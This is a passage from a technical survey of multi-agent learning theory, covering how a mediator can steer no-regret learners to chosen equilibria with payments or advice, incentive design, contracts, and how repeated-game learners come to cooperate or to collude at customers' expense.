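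The one-bit method also relies on every agent signalling as prescribed. If agent 1 in the prisoner's dilemma secretly uses ξ = 0.01 while agent 2 uses 0.1, agent 1's payoff counts twice as much as agent 2's. The probability that both signal 1 is then 10⁻⁶ after mutual cooperation but 10⁻⁵ when agent 1 exploits agent 2, so the method selects exploitation. Agent 1 could achieve the same by signalling 0 whenever it receives less than 5. Agent 2 would see only the bits, so it could not directly check whether agent 1 was honest.

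Even after an honest search, either agent could earn 2 more per round by abandoning mutual cooperation. A tolerance of 2 means the agents have agreed to forgo this gain, but the method does not enforce the agreement. Marden and colleagues likewise assume that every agent follows their rule. A designer who controls all the agents can ensure this. In a team game, the agents' owners have no reason to tamper with the signals, because an outcome that is worse for the group is also worse for each owner.

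## Payments and advice that lead learners to a chosen equilibrium

A designer who cannot write the agents' algorithms may still be able to change what the agents earn. For example, a city can subsidise certain routes without knowing how drivers' navigation apps learn. In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (2026, first presented in 2024), Zhang, Farina and colleagues study what such payments can achieve if the average payment must shrink to zero. They call the outside party that makes the payments a mediator, and its task steering.

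The mediator knows the game and picks one of its equilibria as the target. It does not know how the agents learn, only that each agent's total regret after T rounds is at most some R(T) that grows more slowly than T. In every round, it promises each agent a nonnegative payment for each possible outcome, and the agents' payoffs include these payments. Steering succeeds if, as T grows, the average payment goes to zero and the frequencies of outcomes approach those of the target equilibrium.

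The mediator may have both a per-round budget, which limits what it can promise an agent in one round, and a total budget, which limits what it pays over all rounds.

### Promises that cost almost nothing

Suppose the mediator in the stag hunt promises 2 + α to an agent that hunts stag alone, and α to each agent when both hunt stag, where α is a small positive number. The agents then face this table:

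| | stag | hare |
|---|---|---|
| stag | 4 + α, 4 + α | 2 + α, 3 |
| hare | 3, 2 + α | 2, 2 |

Hunting stag now earns an agent at least α more than hunting hare, whatever its partner does. The large promised payment removes the risk of hunting stag alone, and once both agents hunt stag, the mediator pays each of them only α. α must stay positive, because otherwise two agents that always hunted hare would have no regret, as each would also have earned 2 by always hunting stag instead.

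An agent that hunts hare in k rounds earns at least αk less than constant stag would have earned, so k is at most R(T)/α. The mediator pays an agent α in at most T rounds, plus 2 in each round in which only the partner hunts hare. The average payment to one agent is therefore at most

α + 2R(T)/(αT).

A smaller α makes compliance cheaper but allows the agents more time to comply. If R(T) is √T, the bound is lowest at α = √2 · T^(−1/4):

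| Rounds T | α | Largest share of hare | Average payment per agent, at most | Total per agent, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 0.14 | 7% | 0.28 | 2,800 |
| 10⁸ | 0.014 | 0.7% | 0.028 | 2.8 million |
| 10¹² | 0.0014 | 0.07% | 0.0028 | 2.8 billion |

Making the average ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many rounds, and the total keeps growing even though the average falls.

The same design works for any pure equilibrium of any one-shot game. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the mediator promises to pay a complying agent α if all the others comply and 1 + α if someone does not. Complying is already a best reply when all the others comply, and the extra 1 covers anything the agent could lose by complying when someone does not. Zhang, Farina and colleagues prove that if regret grows like √T, both the average payment and the distance from the target equilibrium shrink at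 the rate T^(−1/4).

The method fails in the prisoner's dilemma because mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. An agent gains 2 by defecting when the other cooperates, so the mediator has to pay each agent at least 2 in every round for as long as it wants both to cooperate. The mediator also promises to pay an agent that cooperates alone. That promise costs nothing once both cooperate, but the mediator must still pay a total of at least 4 per round to sustain mutual cooperation.

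### The price of an outcome

Monderer and Tennenholtz (2004), in *K-Implementation*, had already calculated such prices. Their interested party also commits to nonnegative payments, but assumes only that agents avoid dominated strategies, meaning strategies that some alternative never does worse than and sometimes beats. Steering needs a slightly stronger incentive, because an agent can have no regret while playing a dominated strategy. In a finite game where every agent has at least two strategies, the price of making joint action z the only undominated one is

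k(z) = Σᵢ max [Uᵢ(xᵢ, z₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(z)],

where the maximum runs over agent i's actions xᵢ. It is the sum of what the agents could gain by deviating alone, and it is zero exactly when z is an equilibrium.

In one of their examples, two agents each choose between a fast server, worth 6 to an agent using it alone, and a slow one, worth 4. If they choose the same server, each gets half its value. The interested party promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both choose the fast server, and agent 2 a payment of 10 if both choose the slow one. Choosing the fast server is now dominant for agent 1 and choosing the slow one for agent 2, so they use different servers and the party pays nothing.

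A price of zero says nothing about whether an outcome is good. Both agents playing b in the team game costs as little as both playing a, and a mediator could hold the agents at hare as cheaply as at stag. In the prisoner's dilemma, the prices even favour exploitation:

| Target | Total payoff | Price per round | Payoff minus price |
|---|---|---|---|
| both cooperate | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| only one cooperates | 5 | 1 | 4 |
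| both defect | 2 | 0 | 2 |

A mediator that maximised the total payoff minus its own spending would pay one agent 1 to cooperate while the other defects. Tossing a coin each round to decide which agent cooperates would be fairer and cost the same. If the mediator counted the payments as a transfer rather than a loss, mutual cooperation would be best again.

Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a given budget is enough to keep the agents within a set of acceptable outcomes, so the cheapest payment plan can be hard to find.

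### Why the total budget has to grow

Zhang, Farina and colleagues prove that no fixed total budget is enough to steer every kind of no-regret learner. To apply their argument to the stag hunt, suppose the mediator can spend at most 100 in total, and both agents hunt hare whenever neither could gain by switching alone under the current promises. The mediator can get one of them to switch only by promising that agent more than 2 for hunting stag alone. The agent takes the money and goes back to hare when the offer ends. The mediator can pay for this fewer than 50 times. In all other rounds hare is a best reply to hare, so the agents' total regret stays bounded even though they both hunt hare in all but those few rounds.

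Few real learners are this hard to steer. Gradient learners that both hunt stag with a probability above 2/3 keep moving towards stag without payments, so a temporary subsidy that brought them above that threshold would be enough. The impossibility arises because the mediator knows only that the agents have no regret. A mediator that knows more about the learning rule may be able to pay less.

### When the mediator sees only the path of play

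In games where agents move in turn, what the mediator observes becomes important. A full strategy specifies what an agent would do at every decision point, including those that play never reached. If the mediator sees full strategies, it can pay each agent a small bonus for following the target and compensate it for any payoff it loses when others deviate. The agent then learns as though everyone else were following the target. A per-round budget of three times the largest payoff is enough, and the rate is again T^(−1/4).

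A mediator usually sees only the moves that the agents made. Zhang, Farina and colleagues use an extended stag hunt to show that, under this restriction, for any fixed cap on payments per round there is a game in which steering fails. With ten agents, their example has eleven equally likely situations. In each of the first ten, a different agent chooses alone and gets 1/2 for hare and nothing for stag. In the eleventh, the agents choose one after another, starting with a random one. If an agent chooses hare, the round ends and everyone gets nothing. If all choose stag, each gets 1. No agent can tell which situation it is in.

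Everyone choosing stag and everyone choosing hare are both equilibria, but each agent averages 1/11 per round in the first, twice what it gets in the second. If the agents are at the hare equilibrium, an agent that switches to stag loses 1/22 per round on average, which the mediator has to make up. The mediator could pay the agent for choosing stag when it is alone, but it would have to keep paying after everyone had switched, because the agents could return to hare if it stopped. Its only other option is to pay when the agent starts the group hunt with stag and the next agent chooses hare. That happens in one round out of 110, so the payment would have to exceed 5. With n agents it would have to exceed n/2, which is more than any fixed cap on payments allows once n is large enough.

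Promising a payment that grows with the length of the run, T, avoids this problem. In TrajectorySteer, every agent receives α if all have followed the target on the path of play. Otherwise, each agent that has followed it receives a large payment P. The mediator sets P proportional to T^(1/8) and α proportional to T^(−1/8). The proof is harder than in one-shot games because following the target need not become a dominant strategy. An agent's reason to comply depends on the others complying, so Zhang, Farina and colleagues have to show that all the agents' deviations become rare together. The average payment shrinks like T^(−1/8) and the distance from the target like T^(−1/4).

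These rates hide large constants. The theorem applies only when α = 4|Z|^(1/2) · ε^(1/4) is at most 1, where |Z| is the number of ways the game can end and ε is the average regret per round. With 100 endings and a total regret of √T after T rounds, meeting this condition takes more than six trillion rounds.

### Advice, and targets found along the way

Payments alone cannot always hold agents at an equilibrium in which they randomise. Suppose two agents each get 1 for matching actions and −1 for different ones, while a third party suffers badly whenever they match. In the best equilibrium for the group, both agents randomise evenly and match only half the time. But agents that settle on matching every time have no regret. To stop them from doing so, the mediator has to offer a payment of more than 2 for a mismatch, which the agents can then collect by mismatching.

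A mediator can solve the problem by advising each agent privately. In each round it draws a joint action from the desired distribution and tells each agent only its own part. Following the advice is then a single fixed strategy, so the earlier methods can steer agents to it with vanishing payments. In the three-agent game where each agent wants to differ from the next, a mediator could use this method to lead the agents to the correlated equilibrium in which each gets 2/3, instead of the 1/2 they get from randomising independently.

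The mediator also doesn't have to compute the best equilibrium beforehand. In the online version, it runs a no-regret algorithm of its own over possible ways of giving advice. This algorithm rewards advice that serves the mediator's objective and penalises advice that the agents could gain by disobeying. The next table compares the guarantees, all for agents with regret of order √T:

| Setting | Average payment | Extra rounds for a tenfold cut |
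|---|---|---|
| One-shot game, known target | T^(−1/4) | 10⁴ times as many |
| Moves in turn, full strategies visible | T^(−1/4) | 10⁴ times as many |
| Moves in turn, only the path visible | T^(−1/8) | 10⁸ times as many |
| Target computed while steering, full strategies visible | T^(−1/6) | 10⁶ times as many |

### Steering in four test games

Zhang, Farina and colleagues tested TrajectorySteer on a three-player version of Kuhn poker, a small poker game, and on three two-player games. In Sheriff, a smuggler offers bribes to an inspector. In Battleship, players place ships on two-by-two grids and fire twice each. In the ridesharing game, two drivers race to serve requests on a map. The agents used CFR+, a no-regret algorithm for games with hidden information. The target was the equilibrium with the highest total payoff, except in poker, where the players' payoffs always sum to zero and the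 target favoured player 1. The mediator paid nothing in the first ten iterations.

The agents reached the target value in all four games and under every equilibrium concept tried. A higher cap on payments got them there sooner but cost more. In most cases, a cap of 8 or less was enough for them to reach the exact equilibrium after finitely many iterations. These runs kept P constant and adjusted α to how far the agents still were from complying, rather than using the theorem's settings, which Zhang, Farina and colleagues call very extreme. The results therefore show that CFR+ is much easier to steer than the worst learner the theorem allows for.

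### Learning what the agents want by paying them

All these methods require the mediator to know the agents' payoffs. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removes this requirement for one-shot games. With a single agent, the mediator starts with equal payments for all actions. After each round, it lowers the payments for the actions the agent favours and raises the others, keeping their sum constant. On average, the payments come to offset the agent's preferences. If action a is worth 0.7 to the agent and b is worth 0.3, the payments average about 0.8 for a and 1.2 for b. From the difference of 0.4, the mediator learns how much more the agent values a than b.

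With several agents, the mediator studies one at a time. It signals to the others what to play and pays them 2 for obeying, which outweighs any payoff in the game because payoffs lie between 0 and 1. It repeats this for every combination of the others' actions. Learning all preferences to within ε takes a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε² and polynomial in the number of joint actions. The mediator can then compute the correlated equilibrium with payments that maximises its own utility minus what it pays, and steer the agents there. Over T rounds, its average result falls short of that optimum by an amount of order T^(−1/4). Against some no-regret learners, no mediator could do better than the optimum in the long run, even if it knew the game from the start.

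Behaviour reveals payoffs only up to strategic equivalence. If each agent's payoff in the prisoner's dilemma were 4 lower whenever its partner cooperates, the agents would behave as before, but mutual cooperation would give each of them −1 and mutual defection 1. A mediator that observed only their choices could not distinguish the two games, so it would not know whether mutual cooperation or mutual defection was better for them. The mediator therefore needs an objective from another source, because the agents' choices alone don't determine which outcome maximises their welfare.

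*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) extends the approach to games where agents move in turn and the mediator sees only the path of play. The mediator estimates how much worse an action is than the best one at a decision point by attaching a bonus to that action. The disadvantage is at most about the size of the bonus if the agent takes the action at least three-quarters of the time, and at least about that size if the agent takes it at most a quarter of the time. The mediator narrows the range using two bonuses at a time, until the estimates are good enough to determine which advice the agents would follow.

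Yorulmaz and Başar combine these tests with steering and prove that play approaches the mediator's best correlated equilibrium at the rate T^(−1/4), while average payments shrink at the rate T^(−1/8), up to logarithmic factors and with high probability. This settles a question that Zhang, Farina and colleagues left open, but only for agents that have no regret within each context. A context is a label that the mediator shows an agent, and the agent has to learn separately for each label. The mediator changes the label with every test so that earlier payments don't influence the result. An agent that carried its experience from one label to the next could violate the assumption. Zhang, Chen and colleagues also need a separate guarantee for each signal, but they need far fewer signals.

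The number of tests is another obstacle, because the method tests the available actions at each reachable decision point for every combination of the agents' complete plans. Two agents with ten two-way decisions each have about a million such combinations, which can require up to 42 million tests. Payments also don't shrink to zero during testing. Zhang, Chen and colleagues show that, in the one-shot setting, the minimum total payment needed to learn a game is proportional to the number of rounds the learning takes.

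Steering is even harder for an outsider who cannot offer payments. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) considers a player that can influence a learner only through its own moves. Zhang, Chen and colleagues cite impossibility results for inferring the learner's payoffs in this setting.

### Agents with an unknown learning rule

Huang, Thoma and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty*, question whether no-regret learning is the right assumption, because it usually requires an agent to process its whole history, whereas people rely heavily on recent experience. Their agents update using only the current joint policy and rewards, and the game may have several states. The mediator knows the game and a finite list of possible learning rules that includes the true one. It adds nonnegative rewards for T updates, aiming to bring the final policy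 close to the target at a reasonable cost.

A mediator can steer agents that learn by a common form of policy gradient if it knows their learning rule. From any starting policy that gives every action a positive probability, it can bring the agents as close to the goal as it likes with large enough rewards and enough updates. It sets the rewards so that each action's advantage is proportional to log(π\*/π), where π\* is the action's target probability and π is its current one. The agents then raise probabilities that are too low and lower those that are too high. If the mediator doesn't know the learning rule, it can first try rewards that make the candidate rules behave differently, then steer using the most likely one.

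In a stag hunt, Huang and colleagues compared three strategies for the mediator. The agents were either slow or fast learners, and success meant coming within 0.01 of the best total payoff after 500 updates:

| Strategy designed for | Slow learners: success, cost | Fast learners: success, cost |
|---|---|---|
| slow learners | 99%, 10.6 | 100%, 8.2 |
| fast learners | 13%, 7.6 | 100%, 5.6 |
| either, judging by behaviour | 87%, 10.5 | 99%, 6.1 |

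A wrong guess about the learning rate can therefore make the steering fail or waste money, and adapting to what the agents do avoids most of the damage. In a grid-world version, where the agents used neural networks and the mediator saw only their recent movements, steering still led them to hunt the stag. These tests measured the agents' policy when the payments ended. Agents that have learned to hunt stag have a reason to continue afterwards, but agents paid to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma would not.

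### Agents that exploit the payments

An agent that learns slowly collects subsidies for longer. Huang and colleagues simulated this with ten agents that could be "avaricious", meaning that they reduce their learning rates when payments exceed a threshold. Each agent had one of two thresholds or none, giving 3¹⁰ (59,049) possible groups. Small payments cannot reveal which agents are avaricious, because those agents behave like the others below their thresholds. An exploration strategy trained to tell the types apart identified them almost perfectly within 30 updates, while random variation in the payments took more than 300. However, the mediator was given a list of possible behaviours that included the correct one. An owner who designed an agent to exploit payments could give it a behaviour that is not on the list.

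Agents can also collude. In the server example, the interested party never expects to pay the 10 it promises agent 1 for sharing the fast server. But if the agents do share it, they receive 3 each plus the 10, or 16 together, compared with 10 when they use separate servers. Agent 1's owner could therefore pay agent 2's owner to share the fast server. A promise just above 1 would have made the fast server dominant for agent 1, and the agents would have received only about 7 together for sharing it, so they would have gained nothing by colluding. TrajectorySteer cannot always keep its promised payments this small. When one agent deviates, all the others collect P, which grows with the length of the run, and the owners could take turns deviating. The theorem excludes this by assuming that each agent has no regret, but the regret that the mediator assumes does not include side payments between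 owners.

Promises also have to be credible. The mediator in the stag hunt must be able to pay 2 + α to a lone hunter at any time, even though the aim is never to make this payment. Agents that doubt the mediator can pay have little reason to risk hunting stag.

### Incentives that follow the agents

In steering, the mediator fixes its target or computes it from the agents' payoffs. Adaptive incentive design instead adjusts charges or subsidies step by step as the agents learn. *Inducing Social Optimality in Games via Adaptive Incentive Design* (Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2022) bases each agent's incentive on its externality, which is the marginal cost of its choice to society minus the marginal cost to itself.

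Suppose 20 drivers can each take a 20-minute detour or a road on which the trip takes as many minutes as there are cars on it. Without a toll, they all end up on the road, which is then as slow as the detour, so trips average 20 minutes. If half of them took the detour, the average would be 15. Each additional car on the road delays every other car there by a minute, so the total delay it causes others, its externality, is about as many minutes as there are cars on the road. With ten cars on the road, a toll worth ten minutes to drivers makes the road and the detour equally attractive, and nobody gains by switching.

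The planner has to approach this toll slowly. If it saw 20 cars and immediately charged the equivalent of 20 minutes, everyone would take the detour. The planner would then see an empty road and remove the toll, and the road would fill again. If it instead moves the toll a tenth of the way towards the current externality each time, and lets the drivers settle between changes, the toll rises from 0 to 2, then 3.6, then 4.9 minutes, and approaches 10. In the general method, the planner also learns more slowly than the agents.

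Maheshwari and colleagues prove that whenever incentives and behaviour both stop changing, the outcome is socially optimal. They prove convergence only under certain conditions, which some routing games, Cournot competition (where firms choose how much to produce) and some network games with quadratic costs satisfy. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents* (2024) proves that tolls converge to the congestion-minimising prices from nearby starting points. A planner that can charge tolls also has an advantage over a mediator that can only pay. For example, the fine of 3 that makes cooperation dominant in the prisoner's dilemma costs the planner nothing.

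### Contracts between the agents

Agents can provide such incentives themselves if they can make binding agreements. Suppose the two agents in the prisoner's dilemma sign a contract under which a defector pays the other agent 3. Like the fine, this makes cooperation dominant, and it also compensates a cooperator whose partner defects. Since nobody defects, neither agent pays anything. The mediator had to pay 4 per round for the same outcome because it could reward cooperation but not punish defection.

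*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) adds such contracts to stochastic games. If the agents can observe everything relevant and the range of possible contracts is rich enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium is socially optimal. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if the agents' strategies remain an equilibrium from every point that play could reach. The agents' payoffs may still be unequal. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer could demand almost 2 per round in return for signing, because its partner would otherwise get only 1 from mutual defection.

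The theorem also doesn't show that learners will find the equilibria it describes. An agent must learn which contracts are worth proposing, but it can judge a contract only by how the others behave after signing it, and they are still learning how to behave under it. Christoffersen and colleagues report that learning in this larger game is difficult in practice, and they propose a training method, MOCA, which led to high total returns in their experiments. That evidence is experimental, and someone still has to enforce the contracts.

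## Cooperation when the agents' interests conflict

Agents in a prisoner's dilemma can cooperate without contracts or outside payments if they expect to meet again, because each can make its later behaviour depend on what the other does now. Repetition creates equilibria in which both cooperate, but it also creates many others, and ordinary learners often fail to reach the cooperative ones.

### When retaliation makes cooperation worthwhile

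Suppose both agents cooperate until one of them defects, and then both defect forever. An agent that keeps cooperating gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − γ). An agent that defects gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperating is at least as good if

3/(1 − γ) ≥ 5 + γ/(1 − γ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4γ, so the discount factor must be at least 1/2. The threat is credible because once both agents defect, neither gains by cooperating alone.

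The discount factor can also stand for the probability that another round follows. If the agents knew which round was last, they would defect in it, since no retaliation could follow. They would then have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning rules out cooperation in every earlier round.

Retaliation doesn't have to be permanent. A defector gains 2 at once, and each later round of mutual defection costs it 2 compared with cooperation. A punishment of k rounds therefore deters defection if γ + γ² + … + γᵏ is at least 1:

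| Rounds of punishment | Smallest sufficient discount factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | none below 1 |
| 2 | 0.618 |
| 3 | 0.544 |
| permanent | 0.5 |

Short punishments require more patience, but they do less damage when an agent mistakes cooperation for defection. Tit-for-tat needs a discount factor of at least 2/3, because an agent facing it can collect 5 every second round by alternating between defecting and cooperating.

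### The folk theorem

An agent's security level is the most it can get when the others act to minimize its payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma this is 1. By the folk theorem, if some sequence of joint actions gives each agent an average payoff above its security level, and the agents are patient enough, then some Nash equilibrium of the repeated game produces those averages. In this equilibrium, the agents follow the sequence, and if one departs from it, the others hold that agent to its security level from then on.

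Mutual cooperation is only one of these outcomes. Suppose the agents cooperate for three rounds, agent 1 then exploits agent 2 for two rounds, and the pattern repeats. Agent 1 averages 3.8 per round and agent 2 averages 1.8. With γ = 0.9 and permanent defection as the threat, agent 2 still does better by accepting this pattern than by resisting it. Even at the start of the two rounds of exploitation, accepting is worth about 16 to agent 2, compared with 10 for resisting.

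*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen et al., 2017) points out that the repeated prisoner's dilemma has infinitely many equilibria. A theorem that learners converge to "an equilibrium of the repeated game" therefore has to specify which one, since both the pattern above and permanent defection are equilibria.

### What ordinary learners find

Foerster and colleagues tested learners that remember only the last round. Each agent's policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Each agent received −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. The discount factor was 0.96, well above the threshold for permanent retaliation, which was again 1/2. Yet agents that followed their own gradients averaged −1.98 per round over 50 runs, so they defected almost all the time.

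Q-learners can learn to cooperate if they start with suitable Q-value estimates. In *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) study two agents that share one table of Q-values and remember the last round. They prove that such agents can move from always defecting to the Pavlov policy, also called win-stay, lose-shift. A Pavlov agent cooperates if both agents made the same choice in the last round, and otherwise defects.

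Two Pavlov agents respond to a single defection with one round of mutual defection and then cooperate again. As the table of punishments shows, one round is too short to deter defection with the payoffs used so far. Bertrand and colleagues' theorem requires γ to exceed (5 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 1, so it does not cover this game. If the payoff for mutual cooperation were 4 instead of 3, the threshold would fall to (5 − 4)/(4 − 1) = 1/3.

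Take that version of the game with γ = 0.6. Let Q(DD, C) be the estimated return from cooperating after both agents defected, and Q(CC, C) the estimated return from cooperating after both cooperated. For agents that start by defecting and do not explore, the theorem requires

2.5 < Q(DD, C) < 5.3 < Q(CC, C) < 10.

Here 2.5 is the true return from permanent mutual defection, and 10 is the return from permanent mutual cooperation. Q(CC, C) must also exceed the initial estimate for defecting after mutual defection. Learning then goes through three phases:

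1. Both agents defect, and their estimate for defecting after mutual defection falls towards 2.5. Once it drops below Q(DD, C), they try cooperating.
2. They still defect after mutual cooperation, so they alternate between cooperating and defecting together. Their estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation falls towards 5.3. Once it drops below Q(CC, C), they keep cooperating.
3. Q(CC, C) rises towards 10, and their policy no longer changes.

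This result depends largely on the agents sharing a table. Without exploration, they always make the same choice, so neither ever defects against a cooperator. The payoff of 5, which creates the temptation to defect, therefore never enters their estimates.

Bertrand and colleagues extend the result to agents that explore with a small fixed probability η. If η and the learning rate are small enough, the agents reach a cooperative policy with probability at least 1 − δ, in a number of rounds inversely proportional to the learning rate. But this policy may be either Pavlov or "lose-shift", under which the agents cooperate only after mutual defection. Two lose-shift agents alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so their average payoff in the example is 2.5 instead of 4.

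In the experiments, smaller learning rates and less exploration made cooperation more likely, and no pair cooperated at η = 0.2. Agents with neural networks also learned Pavlov when they trained first against a random opponent and then against themselves. Bertrand and colleagues call self-play crucial to their proof. They cite simulations in which separate learners play Pavlov most of the time but keep switching between strategies.

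### Testing beliefs about the other agents

Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, give a learning rule for separate agents and characterise the equilibria it selects. It applies to discounted stochastic games with any finite number of agents. Each agent holds a belief about how the others act in every state, with all probabilities rounded to a finite grid. Learning proceeds in epochs of four steps:

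1. **Play.** All agents keep their policies fixed for the whole epoch. Each records the states, its own actions and a signal about the others' actions, which may be noisy.
2. **Test.** With a fixed probability, each agent tests whether its belief is within a distance τ of the others' actual policies in every state. It compares how well its data fit the best explanation within that distance and the best explanation overall.
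3. **Update the belief.** If the test rejects the belief, the agent draws a new one at random. If the belief passes, the agent still draws a new one with probability ξ^(fᵢ(Vᵢ)), where ξ is a small number, Vᵢ is the return that the agent expects under its belief, and fᵢ is a positive, increasing function that the designer chooses. An agent that did not run the test keeps its belief.
4. **Update the policy.** The agent adopts a smooth best reply to its belief, which maximises its expected return plus a small bonus for randomness.

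In the stag hunt, let fᵢ convert returns into payoffs per round, and let ξ be 0.1. When both agents hunt hare and have correct beliefs, each test leads an agent to explore with probability 0.1², or 1%. When both hunt stag, the probability is 0.1⁴, or 0.01%. The agents therefore leave the hare equilibrium far more often than the stag equilibrium, and as ξ shrinks they spend nearly all their epochs hunting stag.

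Wang and Wu prove that a combination of beliefs and policies is stochastically stable if and only if every agent's belief is within τ of the truth and the combination has the highest possible value of

min fᵢ(Vᵢ), taken over all agents i.

With suitable settings for τ, the grid and the bonus for randomness, each selected joint policy is an ε-equilibrium, possibly one in which agents randomise.

The minimum matters because one agent's exploration can lead all the agents to change their beliefs. An agent that explores may adopt a belief that makes it behave quite differently. The other agents' beliefs then fail their tests, so they draw new ones too. The agent with the lowest transformed value explores most often, so it largely determines how long an outcome lasts. With ξ = 0.1 and payoffs of 6 and 1, the agent receiving 1 explores after 10% of its tests. With payoffs of 3 each, both agents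 explore after only 0.1% of their tests. If both outcomes were equilibria, the rule would select the one with equal payoffs, although its total is lower.

Tests must be very reliable, because frequent errors would disturb good outcomes as well as bad ones. In the stag hunt example, the theorem requires an error probability of at most one in a billion. Wang and Wu construct a test that achieves any required accuracy if epochs are long enough. Agents must also be able to reach every state from every other state, and different policies must produce different distributions of signals.

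Wang and Wu apply the theorem to repeated games by treating the last L public signals as the state. They prove that longer recall never lowers the selected minimum. Longer recall adds candidates without removing any, because an agent that remembers L + 1 signals can ignore the oldest one and use any strategy that relies on the last L.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that remember just the last round can retaliate permanently by cooperating only if both cooperated in that round. If γ is above 1/2, the signals are accurate and the learning parameters are fine enough, the candidates therefore include an equilibrium worth nearly 3 per round to each agent. No outcome gives the worse-off agent more than 3, so every selected outcome gives both agents close to 3. Agents need a longer memory when the signals contain random noise. With a 1% chance of a false alarm in each round, permanent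 retaliation would end cooperation after about 100 rounds on average, whereas agents with a longer memory can punish for a few rounds and then resume cooperating.

Like other results on stochastic stability, the theorem does not bound how long convergence takes. The agents also have to coordinate their epochs, know how the game works and, in repeated games, restart it many times within an epoch to collect enough data on the opening rounds. The prisoner's dilemma with a recall of five rounds already has 1,365 possible histories, and each agent needs a belief for every one.

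### Cooperation at someone else's expense

Wang and Wu's main application is Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the total determines the price. Suppose two firms have no costs, each produces a whole number of units from 0 to 6, and the price is 12 minus total output. If both produce 4, the price is 4 and each earns 16, and neither can earn more by changing its output alone. If both produce 3, the price is 6 and each earns 18, but either could earn 20 by producing 4 while the other stays at 3.

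The firms face a prisoner's dilemma. A firm that cheats gains 2 immediately and loses 2 in each round of punishment, so two rounds are enough to deter cheating if the firms are patient. Wang and Wu build an equilibrium of this type, in which the firms produce the cooperative quantities, return to the competitive ones for a fixed number of rounds after any signal of cheating, and then cooperate again.

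The learning rule may select a different outcome from this equilibrium, but that outcome must be at least as good for the firm with the lowest profit, up to a small error. Wang and Wu therefore prove that if recall is long enough, the firms patient enough and the signals accurate enough, the designer can choose learning parameters so that every stochastically stable outcome is collusive. In a collusive outcome, even the least profitable firm earns more than the lowest profit in the competitive equilibrium. The result also requires that all firms use the same function f and that some combination of outputs is better for every firm than the competitive one. If the firms have equal costs and can maximise their joint profit by producing equal outputs, the selected profits can come arbitrarily close to those of a monopoly.

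The firms in this result learn to cooperate, and their customers pay for it:

| | Both produce 4 | Both produce 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 4 | 6 |
| Profits of both firms | 32 | 36 |
| Benefit to customers | 32 | 18 |
| Total | **64** | 54 |

The customers' benefit is the difference between what they were willing to pay and what they paid. A welfare function that covers only the learning agents is higher for the right-hand column, whether it uses the sum, the product or the minimum of their profits. If the function adds the customers' benefit to the profits, it is higher for the left-hand column. A designer who specifies cooperation therefore has to state whose returns count, and whether those of people with no agent in the game do.

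Bertrand and colleagues note that economists treat such cooperation between sellers as a harm, while reinforcement learning researchers usually treat it as a goal. They also cite evidence from German petrol stations, where pricing algorithms spread after 2017. Profit margins rose only where several competitors had adopted the algorithms. This is consistent with collusion between algorithms, but the stations' algorithms may have been nothing like Wang and Wu's.

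### Learning rules that nobody wants to replace

In the Cournot theorem, all firms use the same function f, but a firm might prefer another one. Suppose agents 1 and 2 receive payoffs of 3 each in one equilibrium, and 2 and 4 respectively in another. With equal functions, Wang and Wu's rule selects the first equilibrium. If the owner of agent 2 secretly halves its agent's transformed value, the minimum transformed value becomes 1.5 in the first equilibrium and 2 in the second. The rule then selects the second, which raises agent 2's payoff from 3 to 4.

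Brafman and Tennenholtz addressed this problem in 2003 with the idea of a learning equilibrium. The players are now the principals, meaning the people or firms that deploy the agents, and their strategies are learning rules. With Vᵢ(σ₁, σ₂) for the long-run average reward of agent i when the agents use rules σ₁ and σ₂, the pair is a learning equilibrium if

V₁(σ₁, σ₂) ≥ V₁(σ′₁, σ₂) and V₂(σ₁, σ₂) ≥ V₂(σ₁, σ′₂)

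for all alternative rules σ′₁ and σ′₂. The explore-and-commit method that reaches mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fails this test, because a principal could gain by installing an agent that defects once the search is over.

Clifton and Riché try to construct a learning equilibrium that also maximises a welfare function agreed in advance. Their agents start without knowing the environment and divide time into blocks, each with a learning phase followed by a longer phase in which they use what they have learned. If the other agent cooperated throughout the previous block, an agent learns and then follows its part of the joint policy with the highest welfare. If the other agent departed from the plan at any point, it spends one block learning and using a policy that keeps the other's reward low, then returns to cooperating.

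Their theorem applies to two agents that can check whether each other's actions follow the prescribed rule. It makes six assumptions:

- the value of the learned policies approaches the true value at a polynomial rate;
- the effect of the starting state fades at a uniform rate, whatever policies the agents use;
- rewards are bounded;
- the distributions of states satisfy a technical regularity condition;
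- the learning phases take up a vanishing share of the time;
- the reward of a punished agent quickly approaches its intended low level, whatever that agent does.

Punishment must also be worse for each agent than the welfare optimum. In the usual prisoner's dilemma, a punished agent gets 1 instead of 3. But if exploiting a cooperator gave a reward of 7, exploitation would maximise the sum of rewards, and the exploited agent would get 0. That is less than the 1 it gets when punished, so the threat of punishment would not keep it to the plan. The choice of welfare function therefore affects whether the agents can enforce the welfare optimum.

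Clifton and Riché conclude that under these conditions the two rules form a learning equilibrium and that play converges to a local maximum of welfare. However, their proof appears to omit what a defector gains before the punishment begins. In the construction as written, the other agent keeps cooperating until the end of the block. An agent that defects throughout every second block gets 5 per round in that block and 1 per round in the next. If successive blocks are about equally long, it averages 3, the same as by cooperating. If the reward for exploitation were 5.5, it would average 3.25, and a principal would gain by installing such an agent, although mutual cooperation would still have the highest total payoff. Longer punishments should close this gap in the proof.

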